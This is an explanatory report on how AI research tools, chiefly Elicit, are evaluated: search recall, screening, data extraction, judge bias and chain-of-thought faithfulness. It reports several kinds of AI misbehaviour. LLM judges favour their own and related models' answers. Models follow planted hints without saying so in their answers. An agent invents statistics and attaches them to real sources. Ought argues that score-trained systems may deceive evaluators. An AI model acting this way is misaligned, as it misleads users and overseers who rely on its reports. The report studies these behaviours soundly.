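Prediction-powered inference corrects an automated score without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose an automated judge passes 96% of 10,000 answers. People score a random 300 of them and find 89% right, but the judge passed 95% of those 300. The judge's pass rate was six points too high on the sample, so the tester subtracts six points from 96% and estimates that 90% of all the answers are right.

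The result differs slightly from the human figure of 89% because the judge passed a smaller share of answers in the sample than in the full set. This suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of wrong answers. The 10,000 automated scores help to correct for that sampling error, and the 300 human scores correct for the judge's leniency.

A refined version of the method gives the automated scores less weight when the judge is poor. If the judge does no better than chance, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human scores. If the tool being tested is 90% accurate, the lenient judge in the earlier example would make 300 human scores about as informative as 370. A judge that correctly judged 97% of right answers and 97% of wrong ones would make them about as informative as 1,000.

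The 300 answers must be a random sample of those being tested. Lee and colleagues show that the method gives biased results if the human scores come from an older set of answers with a different accuracy. Their own formula still works in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

### Judges that favour their own family

An automated judge may also prefer answers from its own model or from others by the same company. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Eight models answered every question, and each model scored and ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared each judge's rating of its own answer with the other seven judges' ratings of that answer, so that a judge would not look biased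 just because its answer was good.

| Judge | Places higher it ranked its own answer | Difference in its score for its own answer (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

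All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This bias does not always inflate accuracy scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did but scored them lower. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so the study cannot show whose rankings were closer to a doctor's.

The preference extends to related models. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, though that figure includes each judge's own answer. Awuni and colleagues never let a model judge its own output. They used four families of openly available models from 2024, which are now outdated. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Controlling for human judgements of quality did not reduce the effect.

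Familiar writing may partly explain the family effect. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the text of related models more easily, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had chosen from a shared list. Without labels, the models no longer preferred their own choices. But they gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whoever had made them.

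One precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the model being tested. Elicit sometimes got more trustworthy results this way, but testers do not always do it. *EviStreams* (2026), a study of data extraction for medical reviews, used a judge from the same company as one of the models it tested and acknowledges that it did not measure the effect.

A judge from another company can still have other biases. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, slightly more than judges' average preference for their own answers. When Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of each pair of answers, the judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases.

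## How well do literature-review tools find, screen and extract studies?

Elicit's maker, its customers and independent researchers have all tested it, with results ranging from 38% to 99%. The lowest result is for finding the right studies and then keeping them during screening. The highest are for screening full texts and for extracting details from papers already chosen. Results vary much less when compared within each stage, but those for search still differ widely.

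### Finding the studies

*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, reports the largest test against published reviews. Four of the eight authors work for Elicit and four for the drug company Pfizer. They searched Elicit for the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews and checked which of each review's studies it returned. Average recall was 95.0%.

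*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) reports that Elicit found an average of 39.5% of the relevant studies across four recent reviews, two of them Golder's own. Their preprint, *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*, gave 37.9%. The increase equals what Elicit would gain if it were credited with four breast-reconstruction studies that it found and the original review missed.

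In July 2026, Elicit reported 60.3% recall on BioASQ, a set of questions from biomedical experts who also list papers that answer them. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) repeated that result in August alongside results for general web search engines.

| | Tang and colleagues | Lau and Golder | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Title of the review | Question written from the review's criteria | Expert's question |
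| Results counted | Not stated | Top 500, then screened | Top 50 |
| Papers to find | Included studies with a DOI (a standard identifier) | All eligible studies known | Papers sufficient to answer the question |
| Version of Elicit | 2026 | February–March 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Average recall | 95.0% | 39.5% | 60.3% |

Lau and Golder's figure covers two steps. Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, then screened them, and a study counted only if it passed both steps. Lau and Golder also report how many studies were lost at each step, so the two can be assessed separately.

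| Review | Eligible studies | In the top 500 | Kept after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 27 (47%) | 16 (28%) |
| Physical activity programmes | 51 | 24 (47%) | 13 (25%) |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 40 (77%) | 36 (69%) |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 (53%) | 16 (36%) |

Search alone found 56% of the eligible studies on average. This is the figure to compare with 95.0%, and it is still 39 percentage points lower.

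Some of the difference is probably due to the type of review. The vaping review collected other systematic reviews, and the physical activity review collected economic analyses. The fertility and breast-reconstruction reviews were ordinary Cochrane reviews, like those in the larger test, and search recall averaged 65% across the two.

Elicit's search missed 91 studies from the original reviews, but 76 of them were in Semantic Scholar, the database it was searching. Most of those 76 must have ranked too low to make the top 500 results. If Tang and colleagues counted more than 500 results per search, that alone would raise their recall, but reviewers would have more papers to screen.

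Tang and colleagues also left out any included study without a working DOI. This makes the test easier, because the studies most likely to lack one (conference abstracts, government reports and articles in small or old journals) are also the hardest to find.

Averaging could also hide large failures. Tang and colleagues calculated recall for each review and then took the mean, which gives a review of two studies the same weight as a review of sixty. If a tool found both studies in each of nine small reviews but only 30 of the 60 in a large one, its mean recall would be 95%, even though it had found only 48 of the 78 studies (62%). This example is extreme, and most of the 888 reviews did reach full recall, but a researcher doing a large review needs to know the recall for large reviews.

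The newer version may simply be better. When Elicit compared one search update with the version it replaced on 399 real searches, an automated judge preferred the new results 54.1% of the time (50% would mean no difference). One update of that size could not explain a 39-point gap, but a year of such updates might explain part of it.

In BioASQ, experts listed enough papers to answer each question (a median of six) rather than every relevant paper. A tool therefore gets no credit for returning an equally good paper that isn't on the list. Recall in the first ten results is also capped when a question has more than ten listed papers. With 40 listed papers, for example, it can't exceed 25%.

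Recall also depends on how many results are counted. Elicit's recall on BioASQ was 39.0% in the first 10 results, 60.3% in the first 50, 67.0% in the first 100 and 70.8% in the first 200. Doubling from 100 to 200 results added less than doubling from 50 to 100. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate with each doubling, recall would level off at about 76%, so counting more results would not raise it to 95%.

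BioASQ is more useful for comparing tools, since they all face the same questions. With 50 results per question, the next-best academic search, a keyword search of the OpenAlex database, found 47.4% of the listed papers, and Google Scholar found 40.6%. The comparison with web search engines is weaker. Prasad's rule is to report an engine's score at a given number of results only if it returned that many for 95% of the questions. Yet Prasad reports a score at ten results for Parallel, which returned that many for 45% of the questions. Perplexity, which almost always returned ten results, was only about three points behind Elicit.

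Lau and Golder describe Elicit's precision as a strength, at 41.8% compared with 7.55% for the original searches. But this compares Elicit's results after screening with the reviewers' results before screening. Among Elicit's 500 unscreened results, between 5% and 8% were eligible, close to the original searches' average. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed, which is stronger evidence in its favour. Four were fertility trials absent from both MEDLINE and Embase, the two main medical databases.

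That makes Elicit a good supplement to a keyword search, and the company now presents it that way. In May 2026, Elicit added keyword searches of PubMed and other sources. It also acknowledged that its semantic search, which matches meaning instead of exact words, is less transparent and harder to reproduce.

*Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) points out that leaving out one publication can reverse a review's conclusion, from favouring a drug to favouring a placebo, while leaving out another barely changes the result. The paper proposes rerunning the review's analysis on the studies the tool kept. None of the three search tests did this, so they don't show whether a review based on a search with 95% recall would reach a sound conclusion.

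### Could a published review help a tool find its own studies?

A Cochrane review lists the studies it includes, so a tool tested on a published review may already have access to the answer. If the review was in a language model's training data, the model may have learned which trials belong to the topic. The database the tool searches may also contain the review, with links to the papers it cites. And if the tool uses citations to rank papers, a trial may rank higher because the review cited it.

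A review's title may itself help a tool find the relevant studies, because reviewers settle on the title when they know the topic well, and it tends to use the same terms as the studies they found. A team starting a review of cash transfers might not yet know that some of the relevant trials call them "bursaries" or "stipends".

Lau and Golder chose very recent reviews to avoid this problem, reasoning that the reviews came out after the training of GPT-3, which they took to be Elicit's model. Elicit was using GPT-3 in 2022 and may well have changed models by 2025, but recent reviews were still a good choice. The last search for the vaping review was in November 2024, and Lau and Golder queried Elicit three months later, which left little time for any model to be trained on the answer.

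Tang and colleagues describe no such precaution, so the published reviews may have raised their figure, but nobody has measured whether they did or by how much. Elicit could test this by comparing recall on those of the 888 reviews published before its models' training ended with recall on those published after. A stricter test would be to run the search while a review is still under way, then compare the results with the studies the reviewers finally include.

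### Screening and the choice of irrelevant papers

In early 2025, Elicit tested its screening of titles and abstracts on 58 published reviews. The tool kept 93.6% of the relevant papers and rejected 62.8% of the irrelevant ones.

The relevant papers came from the reviews, but few reviews publish the full list of abstracts they rejected, so Elicit created its own set of irrelevant papers. It entered each review's question into Consensus, another AI search engine, and treated the results as irrelevant, except for papers that a language model judged too relevant.

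This choice means the 62.8% specificity could be too high or too low. Papers at the top of a search on the same question are harder to reject than the off-topic results that fill an ordinary database search, so using them would lower the figure. Removing the papers that seemed too relevant would raise it, because those are the hardest cases. Some of the remaining papers may also have been eligible, since nobody had screened them.

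Elicit then raised its recall figure from 93.6% to about 96.4%. Around half of the wrongful rejections happened because the tool had written poor screening criteria, and the company argued that careful reviewers would correct those criteria before screening. The higher figure assumes that users would spot every bad criterion and that their corrections would prevent all of these rejections.

In case studies from about the same time, Lau and Golder edited Elicit's screening criteria to match those of the original reviews. Elicit still rejected 34 of the 104 studies from those reviews that the search had found, so recall at this stage was 67%. It often gave uncertainty as its reason, for example about the participants' exact ages or whether a study was set in the UK. Abstracts often omit such details, and a human reviewer would normally keep the paper and check the full text.

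Elicit scores each paper on how well it meets the criteria and sets the cut-off automatically. It excluded one breast-reconstruction study that met all the criteria because the study scored 4.8 and the cut-off required more than 4.8. In the physical activity review, Elicit kept nine studies from before 2015 despite an explicit rule against them. Users can override any decision, but they have to notice the mistake first.

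The 2026 test used more realistic irrelevant papers. Tang and colleagues reconstructed the MEDLINE searches behind 108 Cochrane reviews and had Elicit screen 931 relevant and 5,162 irrelevant abstracts. Sensitivity was 96.9% and specificity was 92.5%. A keyword search returns many papers that are easy to reject, so the rise in specificity from 62.8% isn't a measure of progress.

Elicit compares these results with the 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity it gives for two human reviewers working together. The table applies all three pairs of figures to a hypothetical search that returns 5,000 abstracts, 150 of them relevant.

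| Screening by | Relevant papers lost | Full texts left to read |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit, 2025 figures | 10 | about 1,945 |
| Elicit, 2026 figures | 5 | about 509 |
| Two people | 3 | about 1,650 |

On these figures, Elicit misses slightly more relevant papers than two people do and saves them reading more than 1,100 full texts. Elicit does not state whether the people and the software screened the same abstracts. If they didn't, the difference may be due to the papers they screened. The proportion of kept abstracts that are relevant also depends on how many were relevant to begin with. In the 2026 test, 15% of all the abstracts were relevant, as were 70% of those Elicit kept. In the hypothetical search, where 3% are relevant, only 29% of those it kept would be.

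Two people screening abstracts miss far fewer relevant studies than one. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of people screening alone. If two such reviewers made independent mistakes and kept any paper that either of them chose, together they would miss 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.7%. By the same reasoning, one person working with a tool that misses 3.1% would miss 0.4%. The true figure would be higher, because a vague abstract is likely to mislead both. Still, the calculation supports using the tool as a second screener rather than letting it screen alone.

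For full-text screening, Tang and colleagues report that Elicit had 99.5% sensitivity (recall) and 70.1% specificity on 377 papers from 74 reviews. These percentages imply that it wrongly rejected one of 213 relevant papers. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity starts at about 97.4%. Elicit advertises "Up to 99.5% screening recall" on its product page, *Systematic Literature Reviews*. But a paper reaches the full-text stage only if the tool kept its abstract, so recall across both screening stages would be about 96.4%. Including the search stage, which had 95.0% recall, lowers the total to about 92%.

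### Extracting what the papers report

The figures for extraction are higher and vary less, but they depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's answers on 20 randomised trials with summaries that two trained reviewers had prepared for a nursing website. The researchers ran Elicit in August and September 2024, so the results describe an old version.

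| Item | At least as complete as the human answer | Important data missing | Different or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Study objectives | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Outcome measured | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Number of participants | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Sample characteristics | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Interventions | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Intervention effects | 1 | 19 | 0 |

Only six of the 140 answers were different or wrong. A tester could honestly report 96% accuracy by counting only those six as errors, or 50% by requiring complete answers. The stricter standard makes more sense for effects, because a reviewer can't calculate an average effect if the table omits the paper's confidence interval. Bianchi and colleagues add that a less detailed answer isn't necessarily a poor one, since Elicit may have selected different details from the same paper.

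The perfect score for study design is weak evidence of accuracy because all 20 papers were randomised trials. A tool that wrote "randomised controlled trial" every time would have got the basic answer right.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) tested Elicit's data extraction in July 2024 on 30 articles from three reviews. Its precision and recall were both 92%. It scored 100% for study design and population, but 77% for each review's main outcome.

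In that study, an answer missing one data point still counted as correct, while an answer missing more than one counted as a false positive. Elicit's two 92% figures are both 83 divided by 90, because it gave an answer in all 90 cases and 83 of those answers were acceptable. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, scored 91% and 89%, which is close enough to Elicit's scores that the difference could be chance.

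Four of Elicit's 90 answers contained incorrect data, including values that did not appear in the article. All four were among the 30 answers about the main result, which matters most to a review. The rate of incorrect data was therefore 4% overall but 13% for the main result. Two-thirds of the errors that only Elicit made involved tables.

The tests with the highest scores mostly leave such numbers out. Tang and colleagues report 95.6% accuracy on 319 extraction tasks from 28 reviews, covering methods, participants and interventions. Elicit reports 94% accuracy on its standard questions, such as the number of participants, based on its own automated scoring of 128 answers. Even if the automated judge made no mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for a sample that small runs from about 88% to 97%.

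The highest figure for extraction accuracy comes from VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm that used Elicit to expand a review of educational interventions from 50 papers to 550. According to Elicit, the firm compared the tool's answers with manual extraction by experts and found that 1,502 of 1,511 were correct (99.4%). The sample is too large for chance to explain a rate that high. But Elicit does not list the questions or explain how the firm scored incomplete answers, and Bianchi and colleagues' result moved from 50% to 96% depending on the choice of questions and the scoring of incomplete answers.

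Outside medicine, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested Elicit in 2025 on seven reviews from the environmental and life sciences (*Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*). They wrote instructions for extracting 90 data items, tried them on eight papers per review and revised them up to five times. Elicit extracted 70 of the items correctly from at least seven of the eight papers. With the same instructions on eight new papers, only 48 of those 70 items reached that mark, and overall accuracy was about 87%.

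Some of this drop would occur by chance. An item that Elicit gets right 80% of the time has a 50% chance of passing on a set of eight papers, and repeated attempts improve the odds. A team that refines its instructions on a few papers and reports the final score will therefore overstate how well those instructions work on the rest. The 87% is also inflated, because Lagisz and colleagues had already dropped the 20 items that never passed.

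Some of the items that failed would be easy for a person. Elicit often missed funding statements, for example, though it could tell whether a paper had a conflict-of-interest statement. It also treated mentions of ethics approval as evidence that the researchers had registered a protocol. Only three of the six items that asked for a single number passed, but with so few items the difference from other types could be chance. On 26 items that two people also extracted independently, the people disagreed with each other on 1.9% of values, while Elicit differed from the agreed answer on 10.6%.

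*Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* found a smaller gap between Elicit and people. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time about psychological factors in skin conditions, and the human reviewers were right 86.7% of the time. The human error rate was 13% in this study but under 2% in Lagisz and colleagues' comparison, which shows how much the difficulty of the items matters. Tools described as "as accurate as a human" could therefore differ greatly in quality.

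Effect sizes have been tested least. Lagisz and colleagues left them out because the tool couldn't read figures, and could read tables only on more expensive plans. The most relevant evidence for an economist who wants to average the effects of cash transfers on enrolment is Bianchi and colleagues' finding of one complete answer in 20 and Helms Andersen and colleagues' figure of 77%, both from 2024. In May 2026 Elicit announced that it could extract data from charts and tables, but its 96% accuracy figure still did not cover results.

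### When the paper does not contain the answer

An extraction tool also has to recognise when a paper doesn't report what the user asked for. *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* (Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues, 2025) tested Elicit on this in January 2024. The team, mostly from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 11 questions about each of 33 papers on fisheries run by local communities. Human experts found an answer for 74% of the 363 combinations of paper and question, while Elicit gave an answer for all but one.

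The researchers report this as a false-positive rate of 27% of all the combinations. The rate was close to 100% among only the combinations where the experts found no answer.

Elicit's 2025 post quotes the study's finding that the tool had "a negligible false negative rate" and concludes that it missed no key information. The post leaves out the false positives. These explain the low false negative rate, because a tool that answers every question never records a missing answer. They also conflict with the company's stated preference for no answer over a wrong one.

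Some of the false positives were probably good answers. The researchers re-examined 56 answers from Elicit and two set-ups of GPT-4 Turbo that they thought needed a closer look. Of these, 28 represented the paper faithfully, often with details that the person had missed, 21 were truthful but too general, and seven were based on a misreading of the question. Evaluators also rated Elicit's answers above those of both GPT-4 set-ups. Almost every supporting passage that the tools quoted was in the paper, so the main problem was relevance.

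GPT-4o, a model now outdated, has the same weakness. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (2025) found that 5.2% of its answers were completely false, and that false answers were more common when the paper did not report the requested item. Tests that ask only for items reported in the article, such as Helms Andersen and colleagues' test, will miss false answers about unreported items.

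Elicit now cites a randomised trial in which its hallucination rate was 1.0%, matching experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. Random assignment improves on earlier designs. This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one method is worse than another by more than a chosen margin, but Elicit's announcement does not give the margin. It also does not define a hallucination. If the word means invented data, the rate excludes omissions, which were far more common than inventions in the tally of o3-mini's extraction errors.

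### Why the maker's figures tend to be higher

Elicit chooses which tests to run and which results to put in a headline. In May 2026 it summarised its results as 95% for search, 97% for abstract screening, 99% for full-text screening and 96% for extraction "across 994 Cochrane reviews". The full-text figure came from 74 reviews and the extraction figure from 28, but a reader could take the summary to mean that each figure came from all 994.

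Independent tests are published late. In June 2025, Bianchi and colleagues published a test of a version of Elicit from the previous summer, and Elicit had added table extraction in the meantime. Spillias and colleagues' results were 17 months old when they appeared in a journal. A buyer who relies only on independent studies will be reading about a version that is no longer sold.

However, a newer version isn't always better for an existing task. Before Lagisz and colleagues had analysed their results, Elicit moved all users to its "high accuracy" mode. When the researchers repeated the extraction with the same papers and instructions, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%. The drop was borderline statistically significant, and they had tuned their instructions to the old version, which would disadvantage the new one. Users with saved instructions tuned to an older version would have the same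 problem.

Independent studies are also small. A sample of four reviews, 20 trials or 30 articles can reveal a serious weakness but can't establish a rate to within a few percentage points, and the researchers often chose their material for convenience. The company's tests are larger, covering 888 reviews and 5,486 BioASQ questions, and it has published the code and data for reproducing its BioASQ results. The most useful next step would be for outsiders to run the current version on a random sample of the Cochrane reviews the company used, counting every included study and stating the number of search results.

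### Cochrane's test on live reviews

Cochrane is running a comparison that avoids several of these problems by testing AI tools on reviews as people update them. Gartlehner describes the design in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*. The researchers will randomly assign one of two tools to each of 10 to 15 updates. They will compare human-only work with AI-assisted work and full automation for abstract screening, full-text screening and extraction.

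The reviewers' decisions about which new studies to include in an update haven't been published, so the tools can't have learned them. The researchers will also grade errors by severity and trace how they affect the review's pooled results and the reviewers' certainty in the evidence. They will run the fully automated tasks ten times in a day to see whether recall stays the same, and record how long each approach takes, including the time people spend checking.

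According to Cochrane, developers submitted 48 proposals and 18 passed the initial screening. Seven volunteers with expertise in AI methods considered the best nine, dropped two that lacked public evaluation studies and ranked the rest. They chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Elicit was among the nine but was not selected. The other ranked tools are on a waiting list, and one can join the study if either chosen tool falls below the study's limits. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two employers, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge, and states that he has no personal financial ties to either company.

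Whether Elicit meets the study's 80% minimum for screening sensitivity depends on the test. Its sensitivity was 96.9% in Elicit's own 2026 test and 67% in Lau and Golder's case studies, though these figures are for different versions of Elicit and different papers.

The study may be too small to measure the tools' sensitivity precisely. If 15 updates added five new studies each, there would be only 75 relevant papers to identify, and fewer for each tool. Even if one tool screened all 75 and kept 71, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 87% to 98%. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory, and they leave out the search stage, where the results for Elicit differ most.

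Gartlehner expects the study to take six to eight months. His presentation contains no results. In its account of the selection, written for the 2026 study, Cochrane promises to share them when they are available.

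## Does a visible working process count as evidence?

When people can't check a conclusion against a known answer, they often trust it because of how someone reached it. Ought, Elicit's first developer, based the tool's design on this idea. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways to build an AI system. Developers can supervise outcomes by adjusting the whole system until its final results score well, or supervise the process by dividing the task into steps that people understand and checking that each step works. The engineers behind the James Webb Space Telescope, for example, expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

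Ought cared most about questions whose answers come late or never, such as those about policy decisions and the long-term effects of vaccines. A government that drops attendance conditions from a cash-transfer programme may wait ten years to see what the girls in the programme earn. A developer can't train or test a system on results that take so long to arrive, so Ought built Elicit mostly from separate steps modelled on human reasoning.

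Ought also expected this approach to be safer once AI became much more capable. A system trained only to score well tends to do whatever raises its score, so a capable enough system may deceive its evaluators if that is easier than doing the work. Ought hoped to limit this risk by giving each part a small job that people could verify and by not training the parts together on the final score.

The main drawback of supervising the process, as Ought acknowledged, is that the alternative, training a whole system on a single measure, almost always raises that measure. A commenter on Ought's post also objected that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it defining good outcomes. *Iterated Decomposition*, an Ought paper by Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), cites an experiment on maths word problems that partly supports this objection. Feedback on each step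 made the reasoning more accurate but required more human labels.

These arguments are about how to build AI, but someone reading a finished report on cash transfers faces the narrower question of whether the visible steps are a reason to believe it.

### Splitting "Was this a double-blind study?"

In a double-blind study, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the treatment. In August 2022, Ought used the question of whether a study was double-blind to show how a research assistant could divide its work. The system asks about the participants and the researchers separately. For the participants, it asks whether the study used a placebo and whether people knew which group they were in. To answer the placebo question, it finds the relevant paragraphs and asks whether each one mentions a placebo. The reply might be a confidence level and the key phrases, which a person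 can check in seconds.

Reppert and colleagues used this approach to improve Elicit. They tested a simple version on papers with known answers, found the step that had failed, fixed it and tested again. If the tool described a placebo wrongly, it might have found the wrong section or misread the right one, which need different fixes. On papers set aside for testing, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing placebos and from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had kept to the treatment. The models are long outdated, but developers can still use this method.

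The method still relied on outcomes. Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers, so they knew when to look for a faulty step. Decomposition made those gold-standard answers more useful but could not have replaced them.

### What a log can show

Elicit now keeps an audit trail, which is a record of what the tool did. It logs its searches, gives a reason and a supporting quote for each paper it excludes, and links each extracted value to its source. Elicit designed these features around PRISMA 2020, a guideline on what systematic reviewers should report.

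A log is good evidence about why a study was omitted. If a report on cash transfers lacks the Zambian trial, the log may show that no query included the word "bursary", or that the tool found the trial and rejected it. Lau and Golder could explain many of Elicit's incorrect exclusions because the tool had recorded its reasons.

However, a log can document a bad search as thoroughly as a good one, and it may be incomplete. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the steps of six deep research agents, mostly from what their web pages displayed. Grok's page did not show its planning, so they could score Grok on only three of their six measures.

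In the same study, Zhan and colleagues used the logs to see which retrieved evidence the agents ignored. They grouped similar passages and looked at the quarter of groups most relevant to each question. Agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents prefer evidence that many pages repeat, which would make agents more likely to ignore a lone trial that found no effect. But the researchers counted a group as used if the agent relied on any passage in it, so large groups would be counted as used more often even if agents chose passages at random. The researchers had also selected the questions for causing errors, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

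### Reasons in the model's own words

Suppose a tool rejects a trial and outputs the explanation that the participants were boys. A reader can open the trial and check whether they were. It is much harder to check whether that fact caused the rejection, because the reader can't see the computation behind it. The explanation is more text from the same model, so it is weaker evidence than a logged query, which someone can run again, or a separate step, which someone can score.

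Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drives the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the alternative as a shortcut, in which something in the question changes the answer without passing through the written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains that researchers may look for shortcuts by inserting a mistake into the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on what it wrote.

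Another method is to plant a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 exam questions with such hints. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the chain of thought and the final answer for words related to the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
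|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The answers showed no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. The share of cases in which only the chain of thought mentioned the hint ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

The exact shares are uncertain. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", so some matches may have had nothing to do with the hint. The model may also have given some of the wrong answers without the hint, in which case there was no influence to disclose. Young also cites a companion study in which changing only the scoring method shifted measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. Multiple-choice exams differ greatly from research reports, but a user who asks why attendance conditions work so well gives the model much the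 same kind of hint.

Stated reasoning has some value as evidence. According to the research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. On other questions, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. The steps of a difficult effect-size calculation therefore probably deserve more trust than a one-line reason for an easy exclusion. A chain of thought that mentions a bad influence is also a useful warning, though the absence of any such mention is little reassurance.

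Developers can test a stated reason by changing the facts it mentions, as *Position* (2026) describes. In the fictional example, the developer would edit the abstract to make the participants girls and rerun the screening. If the tool still rejected the trial, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

### Finding the part that failed

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, by Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, tests individual steps in current deep research agents. It covers three open-source systems that ranked at the top of a public leaderboard in May 2026. In each, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One of them, MS-Agent, also has a reporter, which writes the first draft.

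The test compares a sentence only with the material given to the part of the system that wrote it. An automated judge first looks for passages in that material that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence counts as a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge checks whether those passages had citations and whether the sentence keeps the necessary ones. A researcher that repeats a searcher's mistake therefore passes, and the test attributes the mistake to the searcher.

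The team sampled up to ten sentences per part on each of 20 questions. It then worked backwards from the orchestrator to find where the final report's errors began.

| System and part | Model | Sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
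| MS-Agent reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but far fewer errors in the report were traced to the researcher. One reason is that the orchestrator doesn't use all of the researcher's notes. Another is that the tracing stops at the first mistake it finds, so when both components got a sentence wrong, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. A perfect orchestrator would therefore not necessarily eliminate the 84.7% of errors attributed to it.

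The systems with stronger models also made a different mix of errors. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 11% in MS-Agent's, and most of the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, hallucinations made up 95%. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source. The model's ability plausibly explains the difference, but the systems differ in other ways, and nobody has run the same system with different models to test this.

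The researchers then tried two repairs on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One replaced the researcher agent's notes with raw snippets from the pages they cited, because only 3.8% of the snippets had a fault. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each repair raised citation recall from 64.5% to just under 70%. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction. The reports' overall quality scores barely changed.

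These gains are encouraging but uncertain. If the published standard errors were independent, the gain in recall would have a standard error of about 5.7 points, which is larger than the gain. Comparing the versions question by question would give a more precise estimate, since they were all tested on the same questions. The judge's labels are also imperfect, matching people's on 76% of 50 sentences.

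### When every step passes

An answer that combines several steps can be wrong even if every step is right. Suppose a paper reports two experiments. In one, only the researchers knew who had the real pill, and in the other, only the participants knew. A tool checks whether the paper describes blinded participants and blinded researchers, and correctly finds the first on page 4 and the second on page 9. It then reports that the study was double-blind, but neither experiment was.

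The remedy is to list the experiments first and ask about each one separately, as Reppert and colleagues suggest for placebos. But someone has to notice that the original division was wrong, and testing the existing steps would not reveal it. Early language models often made errors when combining answers. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models got about 40% of questions wrong even though they had answered all the sub-questions correctly. Among newer agents, Zhan and colleagues found that commercial products often invented a final answer even when no recorded step contained a hallucination.

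People can also miss gaps in the evidence when they check an argument step by step. In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review, made a claim about it and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotes. A second expert added quotes against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. Of the 25 arguments for false claims, nine passed. In eight of those, the judges had overlooked that part of a claim had no evidence.

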